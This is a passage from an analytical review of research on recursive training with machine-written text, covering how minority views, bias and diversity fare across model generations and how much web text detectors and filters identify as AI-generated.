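Bliss persisted better with larger samples. It stayed fairly constant with 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, and with enough starting examples it could last for at least 20 cycles. Drift is also weaker in large samples, but it has no consistent direction, so the frequent declines point to a systematic loss. Each cycle starts from a model without the trait, and a small training set passes the trait on imperfectly. If every cycle passed on 90% of a trait, 35% would remain after ten cycles.

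Unlike a minority view, the trait in these experiments appeared in every text in the starting set and was rare only outside it. Its survival over 20 cycles shows that a model can pass on a belief present in every training document. It doesn't show what would happen if 1% of the documents expressed the belief and the other 99% contradicted it. The evaluation also used only 12 questions per trait, so it could have missed some ways of expressing the trait.

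### When an unusual belief can take over

One procedure did amplify traits reliably. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected, and kept training the same model from cycle to cycle. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew under many settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

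Repeated preference training can therefore turn an unusual trait into a dominant one. But the experiment always counted the newest answers as the preferred ones. If people prefer familiar answers, as they seem to, the same mechanism would train the model away from unusual views at every update. Developers who keep updating one model from user feedback have more reason to worry about this than those who restart from a base model.

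A model's belief can evidently also grow stronger while its arguments for that belief disappear. In one of the chat experiments, the optimistic model reached roughly the maximum score for luckiness while producing mostly lucky emojis. The models trained with DPO stayed more coherent, but their sentences became very short.

### Male nurses and female surgeons

Research on social groups began with images. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained successive image generators and classifiers on the output of earlier ones. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minoritised group disappeared from the data. Choosing training batches that represented every group reduced the harm. This remedy would be harder to use for opinions, because someone would first have to label documents by the views they express.

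In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short professional biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations. They then trained it on biographies it had written itself. In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in others it wrote a new one after seeing three examples. The researchers either kept training the same model from round to round or started afresh each time.

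To measure bias, they had the model read real biographies and choose each person's occupation from two related options, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. The equal-opportunity gap combines these differences into one number, in percentage points, where zero means equal treatment. They also tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

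Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general performance deteriorates. Judging this requires a comparison with the control runs, in which the model was trained only on human biographies. After one round on human text, every run had a gap of 13.2 and an MMLU score of 42.1. The table shows the results after one, two and four more rounds.

| Text in the further rounds | Gap after 1 | Gap after 2 | Gap after 4 | MMLU after 1 | MMLU after 2 | MMLU after 4 |
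|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 34.6 |
| Continued biographies, same model | 15.8 | 15.4 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| New biographies, same model | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 26.9 |
| Continued biographies, fresh model | 17.5 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| New biographies, fresh model | 16.4 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 39.4 |

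One round of synthetic text widened the gap in all four settings and hardly changed MMLU scores, which supports the claim. The later rounds fit it less well. With continued biographies and the same model, the gap grew most between the third and fourth rounds, when MMLU had already dropped to 35.5. The model had started 17 points above guessing and had by then lost more than a third of that advantage, so its performance is hard to call stable.

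But the control's MMLU score fell almost as much without any synthetic text. Repeated training on short biographies evidently makes a small model forget other things, whether people or models wrote the biographies. After four rounds, continued training on synthetic biographies had lowered MMLU by less than one point more than training on human ones, yet the gap was almost eight points wider. The comparison with the control is therefore stronger evidence than the raw scores that synthetic text increases bias before it does general damage.

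A failing model can look fair because it makes mistakes about everyone. In the setting with new biographies and the same model, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then shrank to 13.5 by the fifth round, almost where it started. By then the model's MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing, and it was also worse at recognising occupations. Its falling perplexity doesn't show that it was improving, because Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable.

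In a rough comparison of individual occupations, rare combinations of sex and occupation did not consistently suffer most. About 9% of the nurses in the test data were men. With continued biographies and the same model, the gap by which the model recognised male nurses less well than female nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points over five rounds. But only about 15% of the surgeons were women, and the small gap between male and female surgeons closed completely. Among attorneys, where each sex made up at least 38%, the disadvantage for women rose from 21 to 49 points.

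The alternatives in the test may explain this. The model had to distinguish nurses from physicians and attorneys from paralegals, where a gender stereotype could influence the choice, and surgeons from dentists, where a stereotype probably helps less. The errors seem to follow associations the model already had, as the political shifts did. But the figures for single occupations are unstable. In one of the settings with fresh models, the gap for nurses fell from 49 points to 12 between consecutive rounds.

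These experiments measured how a model treats people, which is only loosely related to whether it preserves their opinions. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues describe a loop in which a group that a model serves badly sends it fewer queries, so less of that group's data is available for later training. This loop is more directly related to opinions, because those held mainly within the group would become rarer along with everything else its members write.

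### Is a view like a word?

The parish council's tally can disappear the way a rare word does, because a model can't work out from general knowledge how many accidents happened in the dark winter. The position that villages should switch off their lamps is much harder to lose. People can word it in thousands of ways, and a model that learns some of them will probably recognise and produce others. Opponents also repeat it. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 documents support the position and a quarter of the rest mention it in order to reject it. It then appears in 32,500 documents, more than three times as many as support it.

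A model could also reinvent the position. Anyone who knows that lamps can burn all night can work out that somebody might want them off. If a model did this unprompted in one document out of every 10,000, a new corpus of 100,000 documents would contain about ten examples even if none of the old ones remained, and the chance of it containing none would be about 0.005%. The position could then return after its share fell to zero, so zero would no longer be an absorbing state. A lost word or accident count would have to come from an outside source, because a model couldn't work it out from what it still knew.

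These protections mainly preserve the position itself, not the reasons people hold it. A critic who writes that some villagers want darkness to save money repeats the position, but gives a reason its supporters may not care about and leaves out the argument that drivers slow down. A model trained on such criticism could state the position when asked but still argue for it poorly, because it would have learned the view largely from its opponents' descriptions.

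An argument, unlike a word, can also decay by losing a step. Suppose an argument has three steps and each rewriting has a 5% chance of dropping any given step. The argument has an 86% chance of surviving one rewriting intact and a 21% chance of surviving ten. If 300 documents contain it and each is rewritten ten times in succession, about 64 complete versions remain on average. If only two documents contain it, there is a 62% chance that no complete version remains. The argument about drivers is therefore less likely to be lost than the tally but more likely to be lost than the position.

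Word counts can also overstate the loss of opinions, because some repetition has little to do with content. In the chains with a shared random seed that Liu and Han examined, one phrase eventually filled every sample from a model. When they sampled the same model with separate seeds, the phrase still opened 46% of the texts, because training had fixed an artifact of the sampling software in the model's weights. The change would look catastrophic in a count of word sequences, but it needn't have changed what the texts argued.

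Rare words are a reasonable model for how isolated evidence disappears, but a poor one for broad positions. In these experiments, the bigger threat to positions was a steady pull in one direction, which can reduce a view expressed in a third of the corpus as easily as one expressed in a hundredth. Anyone relying on the comparison with words would therefore overestimate the danger to some minority views and miss a danger to fairly common ones.

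### The experiment that is missing

Nobody in this field has tracked individual named minority positions, with their supporting arguments and facts, through recursive training at a realistic scale. Most of what such an experiment needs already exists. An experimenter could insert invented disputes into a training corpus, as Wei and colleagues inserted passages for *Hubble*. In each dispute, a position could appear in 10% of the documents on the subject, an argument for it in 0.3%, and a piece of evidence in only two documents.

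An experiment would need invented disputes, so that the base model has no earlier knowledge of them. It would also need real disputes, because the models' existing leanings seem to drive much of the change. No experiment has yet separated the effect of rarity from the effect of those leanings by comparing a rare view that the base model favours with an equally rare one that it disfavours.

Assistants should write the synthetic text in response to realistic requests, because much machine-written text is produced that way. The pool should keep old documents and receive new human ones. As a control, a parallel chain would need the same amount of further training on human text alone. Without such a control, Proskurina and colleagues might have blamed synthetic text for a decline that mostly had another cause. Each chain would also need to be run several times, because many of the increases that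 Roe and colleagues observed vanished when the random seed changed.

At each generation, the experimenter would check whether the item was still in the corpus, whether any prompt could elicit it, whether the model gave it when asked for the other side, and whether it ever appeared unprompted. For the last check, detecting a fall in a view's share from 0.1% to 0.05% with 80% reliability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 47,000 texts on the subject per generation, compared with the 250 that Kovač and colleagues rated.

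## Are successive models and their users becoming less diverse?

If training on AI-generated text were already erasing minority views, newer models should produce fewer rare claims than older ones, because models wrote more of the newer ones' training text. Researchers who compared several years of releases disagree about whether diversity is rising or falling, largely because they counted different things.

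### Turning answers into a count of claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released from November 2022 to August 2025. The 155 topics included general subjects, such as nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War. Each model responded to 200 differently worded requests per topic, once from memory and once with retrieval, for a total of 1.7 million answers.

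Llama 3.1 70B then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million single claims. A smaller model grouped claims that implied each other. Embeddings alone would not have been precise enough, since a claim about Claude Shannon and its denial had a similarity of 0.94. The grouping was good, but an automated check found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims belonged in an existing group, which makes every model look somewhat more varied than it is.

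To score the result, Wright and colleagues used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species. If group *i* contains a share *p*_*i* of all the claims, the diversity is the exponential of the entropy:

*D* = e^(−Σ *p*_*i* ln *p*_*i*).

Suppose a model makes four claims about street lighting equally often. The entropy is ln 4, so the diversity is 4. If one claim instead accounts for 85% of the total and the others for 5% each, the entropy is 0.59 and the diversity is 1.8. The model still makes all four claims, but its answers are slightly less varied than if it made only two claims equally often.

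Comparing equal numbers of claims would understate the difference in diversity between narrow and broad models. Suppose one model draws on 100 equally likely claims and another on 10,000. A sample of 1,000 claims from each would include practically all of the first model's claims but only about 950 different claims from the second. The second model would then look about ten times as diverse as the first, when it is really 100 times as diverse.

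Wright and colleagues corrected for this by matching samples on coverage, the estimated probability that the next claim belongs to a group already in the sample. Coverage is roughly 1 minus the proportion of claims that appear only once. In the example, coverage is almost 100% for the first model and just under 10% for the second. Cutting the first sample to ten claims gives both models about the same coverage. The first sample then contains nine or ten different claims, about a hundredth of the second model's 950, which is the correct ratio. However, the cut discards many of the claims a model rarely makes.

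### More variety than before, less than a web search

Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen, though not at every model size. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. If training on AI-generated text were already narrowing models' knowledge quickly, one would expect diversity to have fallen.

Every model still scored below a simple web search. Wright and colleagues put the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same procedure and found an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5. Search was at least 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but these scores make it 15.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples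 often had lower coverage than the models' samples. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic, so the comparison reflects the diversity available through search rather than what a typical reader sees.

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. From memory, the average score was about 1,130 for small models (mostly up to 8 billion parameters), about 910 for medium-sized ones and about 720 for large ones (27 billion or more). Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Some of the small models' extra variety may also consist of factual mistakes, which small models tend to make more often. The method does not check whether claims are true, so it counts ten different dates for one battle as ten claims.

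Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600. General topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than topics from other countries. Retrieval helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran their searches in the US region, which may have disadvantaged other countries' sources.

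For eight countries, the researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. Some imbalance is unsurprising because all the requests were in English. But it means a fact recorded only in Korean, for example, is less likely to reach someone who asks in English, even if it is well known in Korea.

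### How variety can rise while a view disappears

Total diversity can rise even when a particular view disappears. Suppose an older model makes four claims about street lighting equally often, one of which is that villages should switch their lamps off at midnight. A newer model makes twenty claims equally often, all of them about the benefits of light. The newer model's output is five times as diverse but no longer includes the minority view.

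Hill–Shannon diversity also barely changes when a model loses one rare claim. On a topic with a score of 2,621, removing a claim with a 0.01% share lowers the score by about 0.6. Removing a claim with a 1% share raises it to about 2,680, because the remaining claims are more evenly spread. A model could therefore lose the parish tally, or even a fairly well-known argument, without any visible change in its score.

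The choice of topics makes such losses harder to see. Wright and colleagues chose topics with reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, which they say excludes niche ones. They also asked general questions, such as requests for an essay about a topic, so their results show what models offer, not what they could produce if asked for an opposing view.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a more direct test for rare evidence, using facts that few documents mention and on which sources disagree. Models must answer from memory, and the test checks whether they retain the less common accounts as well as the dominant one. Repeating such a test on successive releases would show whether the less common accounts were disappearing, which an overall diversity score cannot show.

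### Do models increasingly resemble each other?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Wright and colleagues. They asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 to suggest unusual uses for ten everyday objects and to respond to 100 open-ended requests collected by Jiang and colleagues. They grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models within each period.

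The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the open-ended requests. All 1,000 random selections of a model to represent each company gave a decline, so the direction did not depend on which models were chosen.

These results can be compatible with rising epistemic diversity. Suppose two older models each make two claims about street lighting, with no overlap, while two newer ones both make the same ten. Each newer model is more varied, and the pair offers more claims in total, but their answers are more alike, so someone who consults a second model learns less from it than before.

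It is less clear that the models' ideas are converging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. They collected at least 30 answers from every model to each of 279 prompts and applied 25 measures of similarity. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But when they used the same kind of embeddings to match answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%.

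The sentence-level measure probably captures content better than whole-answer embeddings do. When people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the sentence-level measure and 0.42 with the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that answers with different ideas can have very similar embeddings if they respond to the same request. Newer models may therefore be converging on the general subject of an answer while diverging in the details.

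Qiu and colleagues also found that models increasingly repeat themselves when given the same prompt. Of the 22 within-model measures that changed significantly, 17 showed answers becoming more alike. Wright and colleagues might not have detected this, because they varied the wording of their requests. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time someone asks about street lighting may still make many different claims across an essay, a speech and a blog post on the subject. Repeating a question is therefore less likely to bring up a minority view, so the wording of the question matters more.

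Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." Every model answered each of 96 prompts eight times. A model's score is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the other models' answers that match its own, so a higher score means less conformity.

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, but several of the newest Claude models became less so. The six main model lines together showed a weak trend towards conformity, which was no longer distinguishable from chance once Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships.

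The models' answers are very uniform, whether or not they are becoming more so. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older survey of American students. When asked for a fruit, 14% of the students said "orange" first, but it made up only three of the models' 828 answers. The models can still produce "orange", so they haven't lost the less common answers but rarely give them.

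Asking for something unusual made the models' answers only a little more varied. When asked to "Name an unusual fruit," 44 models gave 12 different fruits, compared with four when asked for an ordinary fruit, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Someone who asks an assistant for an unusual argument may get the same one that other assistants give.

### Why release dates are a poor test of recursion

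None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on synthetic text. Developers change a model's size, data, post-training and default settings from one release to the next, and they rarely publish how much of the training text was generated by models. Post-training that encourages more detailed answers could hide a loss of diversity caused by the training data, and a decline in diversity could have nothing to do with that data.

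Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census show how large such an effect can be. Version 3-0324 scored 1.61 and version 3.2 scored 3.23, which means the later model's typical answer was about a third as common among other models as the earlier model's. Both descend from the same base model, so the difference arose in later training. Most of it came from the later model sampling more widely, and the gap narrowed when Parikh requested each model's most likely answer.

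Parikh tested 25 models that let users choose whether the model reasons before answering. Their average score was 1.54 with default settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. As more models reason by default, their answers could become more conventional even if what they have learned stays the same.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares the opening paragraphs of news stories written by two generations of models. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types. Gude and colleagues attribute part of the difference to newer models avoiding specifics such as names, dates and measurements. That would be bad for evidence like the parish tally, which consists almost entirely of such details. But this comparison has the same problem, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were assistants,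 so it cannot separate the effect of model generation from that of post-training. Avoiding specifics may also be sensible when a model has only a headline and three words to work from, because any details it added could be invented.

### What people write to chatbots

Even if models retained every minority view, people might stop expressing some of them after talking to models, which would change the fresh human text available for training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025; a different Qiu) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn the reinforced versions. In its mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people estimate the same quantity, and the people treat the system's estimate as independent evidence although it partly repeats their own. If the system gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the system's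 a weight of λ₂, the group is certain to settle on a false estimate when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1. For 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough.

To look for signs of this loop, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT models over about a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that seemed to come mostly from software using the site as a free service. They then used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and a clustering algorithm to arrange them in a tree, with broader categories nearer the root and specific concepts at the tips.

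Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest category that contains both. If |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |*T*_*uv*| the number in the smallest category containing concepts *u* and *v*, the diversity is

1 − log(average of |*T*|/|*T*_*uv*|) / log |*T*|.

The score ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. If a tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a category of 1,000 concepts, the score is 0.5. Qiu and colleagues focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

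They then used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the diversity scores from before a new GPT version arrived on the site and another to the scores from after, and tests whether the slope changes at that date. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not change the slope on exactly that day.

Qiu and colleagues found that the trend in diversity turned significantly downwards at all three model switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. They call these sudden drops in diversity, but they tested for a change in the trend, which is a weaker result. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of their six combinations of measure and data showed a significant decline, and in one of the others diversity rose slightly.

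They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity, language, date and other factors. After more version changes, diversity was lower on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two. On the main measure, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.07).

Diversity also rose in some of the data. Over the whole period, the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 but more varied in those with GPT-3.5. Occasional users' messages tended to become more varied the more they used the site, perhaps because they were discovering new uses for it. Heavy users' messages tended to become less varied.

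The declines have several other possible explanations. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, which would change the mix of topics without changing anyone's beliefs, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts. A new version may also be better at some tasks and attract more of them. With only three dates, an unrelated event near one of them, such as a school holiday, could also change the trend. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and say they don't know why the declines occurred. A randomized experiment would help identify the cause, for instance by using a browser extension to alter the chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

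Users' habits could also produce a gradual decline in diversity without a feedback loop, though they would not easily explain a change in the trend when the model version changes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that individual users' behaviour is persistent, and describes work by Zhu and colleagues in which people's opening messages became more similar over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also examines how people's opening messages settle into patterns, but draws no causal conclusion.

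The WildChat users may also be unrepresentative. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that they differ from Bing Copilot users and warns against generalising from them to the average chatbot user. In professional journalism, Gude and colleagues found that the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from early 2025 were almost as varied in grammar as those from late 2023 and early 2024.

More fundamentally, lineage diversity, like embedding scores, measures which subjects people bring up rather than what they think about them. It could fall because people had started asking about one election instead of several wars, even if no one's opinions had changed.

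## How much training text is machine-written, and what do filters discard?

How much recursive training can do to a minority view depends partly on how much machine-written text reaches the model. Four proportions are easy to confuse:

1. the machine-written share of newly published pages
2. the machine-written share of all pages online
3. the machine-written share of a web crawl after filtering
4. the machine-written share of the text a model trains on

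Confusing the machine-written share of new web pages with the share of all pages can change the answer severalfold. Jarvis and colleagues, for instance, cite an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. That is close to the best figure for new pages but three times the best figure for all pages, which comes from a year later. Researchers know much less about how much machine-written text remains after filtering and how much models train on.

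### New pages and all pages

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated the machine-written share of new web pages in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew monthly samples, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. For each page, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram v3, on the longest paragraph of the oldest saved copy. They excluded pages without an English paragraph of at least 100 words.

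By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI-assisted pages are human writing with some AI involvement, so they could include an unusual opinion that someone asked a chatbot to polish.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English pages, of any age, from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

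Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. This matches the earlier figure partly by coincidence, because Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share among pages that appeared in a single month, while Bestvater and colleagues covered more than three and a half years of publishing. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample had a publication date, and those pages were not a random selection. If they were typical, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older pages, about a quarter of the pages in the crawl would have appeared since ChatGPT's release. Older pages therefore still lower the machine-written share of the whole crawl, though less each year.

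In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The share is higher for online articles alone. The firm Graphite estimates that AI now writes as many of them as people do, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026).

### How reliable are the detectors?

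Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors before choosing one. Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, in any of five widely used languages. But the test of text length used only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts per length range. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human texts would have a 12% chance of classifying all 20 correctly. Pangram v3 also failed to detect text from two older OpenAI models that were not trained as assistants, so it may miss some writing by base models. Another detector, Binoculars, caught all the GPT-4o texts in plain form but only 88.6% of the same texts inside the code of a web page.

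Bestvater and colleagues used an open detector from the same company. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. An error of that size hardly affects the 10% estimate for all pages, but it makes the figures for .edu and .gov pages almost meaningless. The .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669.

To check the results, Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work, also ran 62,370 of the pages through the company's commercial detector. The two detectors gave the same verdict on 96% of them. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%. Correcting for this gives a score of 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each flagged only about 63% of the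 pages that the other did. The overall percentages are therefore much more trustworthy than the verdicts on single pages, which a developer needs to filter a corpus.

The comparison can't show how much machine-written text both detectors miss. The rise is hard to doubt, because it also appears in simple counts. In dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, though some of that increase may come from people using more em dashes themselves.

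### Are machine-written pages more alike?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the range of viewpoints online shrinks as AI text spreads. The average similarity between page embeddings was 33% higher among AI-generated or AI-assisted pages (0.070) than among the rest (0.053). Both numbers are low because two random web pages have little in common. Months with more AI text also tended to have more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47). They found no significant decline in the variety of writing styles, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing.

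This is weak evidence about opinions, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. AI text is most common on .com sites, so the AI pages may be more alike just because more of them are commercial. A correlation across months also can't separate the effect of AI text from the effects of anything else that changed between 2022 and 2025.

The result on tone may matter more for minority views. AI-generated or AI-assisted pages averaged 0.70 on a scale of positive sentiment, while other pages averaged 0.34. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that a web full of cheerful text could marginalise dissent. That seems plausible, since arguing against a common practice usually means saying what is wrong with it. But product pages are cheerful whoever writes them, so a fair test would compare human and machine-written pages of the same kind.

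### From the web to the training set

Filtering can raise or lower the share of machine-written text. Suppose that share is 10% in a raw crawl. If a quality filter keeps 20% of human pages but 40% of machine-written ones, because they are tidy and fluent, the share rises to 18%. If a detector instead removes 90% of the machine-written pages and 1% of the human ones, the share falls to 1.1%.

For most recent models, outsiders can't tell which of these is more accurate, because most developers no longer list their sources. Developers that did list them, such as Microsoft for its Phi models, combined filtered web pages and older datasets with text generated on purpose. A model can therefore learn from a great deal of synthetic text even if the web crawl contained none. Developers can manage deliberately generated text more easily, since they know where it came from and can ask for variety or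 limit its share.

Dolezal and colleagues conclude from the 35% figure that future models will inevitably be trained on largely AI-generated data. This holds for newly crawled, unfiltered pages, but not necessarily for a training set that combines them with decades of older text. The researchers expect little effect on post-training, which mostly uses newly generated data anyway.

Still, 35% is high enough to worry about. In experiments by Kovač and colleagues, losses had already grown when synthetic posts made up well under 35% of new text, although the exact thresholds probably don't carry over from the small models and social media posts they used.

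### How much error can a filter afford?

A detector helps a minority view only if it doesn't wrongly discard too many of the human documents that support it. In the earlier example, 10% of human texts support a view but only 1.2% of an assistant's answers do. For this example, the last column of the table assumes a detector that removes 90% of machine-written documents and wrongly removes 1% of the human documents that don't support the view. The column shows what percentage of the supporting human documents the detector could also remove before the view ended up worse off than with no filter.

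| Machine-written share of the corpus | View's share without a filter | View's share with the filter | Break-even error on the view's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 42% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 10% |

Even a detector badly biased against a minority view's supporters does more good than harm when half the corpus is machine-written. At 10%, about the current share of all pages, filtering helps less, and a moderate bias would cancel the benefit.

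Drayson and colleagues tested a gentler approach than deletion, for developers who don't know which of their texts are synthetic. They trained a detector that gives each text a score *q* between 0 (human) and 1 (machine-written). They then drew a new training set at random from the old one, with replacement, giving each text a weight proportional to

(1 − *q*)^*b*, with *b* about 7.5.

The new set was half as large again as the old one, and no text could appear in it more than ten times.

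Drayson and colleagues tested a method of weighting the training data on GPT-2 and SmolLM2 over nine generations. In one test, about a third of the data was human and SmolLM2 wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9. SmolLM2's diversity score fell from 83 to 80 with the weighting and to 71 without it, and perplexity rose half as much with the weighting. When human and synthetic texts were equally common, training on the weighted sample worked better than training on the human texts alone. Drayson and colleagues conclude that the method prevents collapse, which they define as doing worse than a model trained only on the human data.

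The weighting heavily penalizes even some text that counts as human. The best cutoff for calling a text machine-written was a score of 0.87, so a text with a score of 0.5 counts as human, but it gets less than an eightieth of the weight of a text with a score of 0.1. Human writing that resembles machine text a little could almost vanish from the training set. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia articles would not reveal this, and all the human text in these experiments came from Wikipedia. The models were also small, and Drayson and colleagues only fine-tuned them.

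The detector correctly classified 94.8% of texts like those it had trained on, but only 86.1% of texts from unfamiliar sources and an unfamiliar model. In a crawl of 100,000 pages, 10% of them machine-written, the detector would flag 8,610 machine-written pages and 12,510 human ones if it were 86.1% accurate on both kinds.

Errors of this kind are particularly dangerous for rare evidence. The parish tally survives in two copies of the same newsletter. The detector gives identical texts identical scores, so the chance of losing both copies is 14%, compared with about 2% if its mistakes were independent. A second copy therefore protects against drift, but not against a filter that discards text because of how it is written.

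### Human writing that looks synthetic

Jarvis and colleagues argue that filters and detectors may remove authentic but rare or reclaimed language while keeping synthetic text and dominant viewpoints, but they did not measure this. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, discarding the least grammatical synthetic stories sped up the loss of variety. That result is consistent with the argument, but the experiment involved no human writing.

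The most relevant measurements come from *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test for screening a whole corpus, or a section of it, before training. The test measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is how far these statistics are from their averages in text from before the spread of generative AI, adjusted for how much they normally vary.

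Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are repetitive, so they can look synthetic even when people wrote them. When Myakala and colleagues used a simple threshold to detect synthetic text, the false-alarm rate was four times the intended rate. Calibrating the test separately for each domain and using better statistical estimates brought the rate close to the target. Developers can therefore correct this bias if they notice it and have a clean sample of the writing in question. They can easily collect contracts, but are less likely to have a sample of writing that expresses a minority view, such as essays against street lighting.

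The score also measures distance but not direction, so text with an exceptionally rich vocabulary can score as high as text with an exceptionally poor one. This could affect unusual human writing, but Myakala and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They did find a risk of discarding too much once the filter removes more text than the amount that is synthetic. In their small fine-tuning test, contamination did not reduce accuracy, so it remains unclear what benefit filtering would have had.

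### When the reference set is incomplete

Many filters keep text that resembles a reference collection of good text. If the reference lacks a minority view, such a filter can do more damage than no filter. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues) proves a version of this. In the paper's setup, a model produces samples in each generation, a filter keeps those closest to a target, and the developer adds them to everything kept so far.

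Without the filter, this is ordinary accumulation, which preserves most of the variety. The filter moves the average to its target and shrinks the variance to zero at least as fast as *t*^(−ψ), where *t* is the number of generations and ψ depends on how the filter selects. The proof assumes that the data are bell-shaped and that the filter's target never changes.

Qiao and colleagues also simulated data with clusters of unequal size. The table shows the weight of the smallest cluster after 200 generations.

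| Samples per generation | Accumulation | Accumulation with filter | Replacement | Replacement with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 21% | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 24% | 16% | 21% | 1% |

Larger samples preserved the small cluster under plain replacement, as one would expect if drift was the danger, but made no difference with accumulation and a filter. In that respect the filter is like sharpening, which a large corpus can't prevent either.

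With accumulation and a filter, the small cluster kept more than half the weight it had without the filter, but the spread of the data fell to between 7% and 14% of its original value. The clusters had probably moved much closer together. For opinions, the equivalent would be a dissenting camp that still exists but argues almost the same thing as everyone else.

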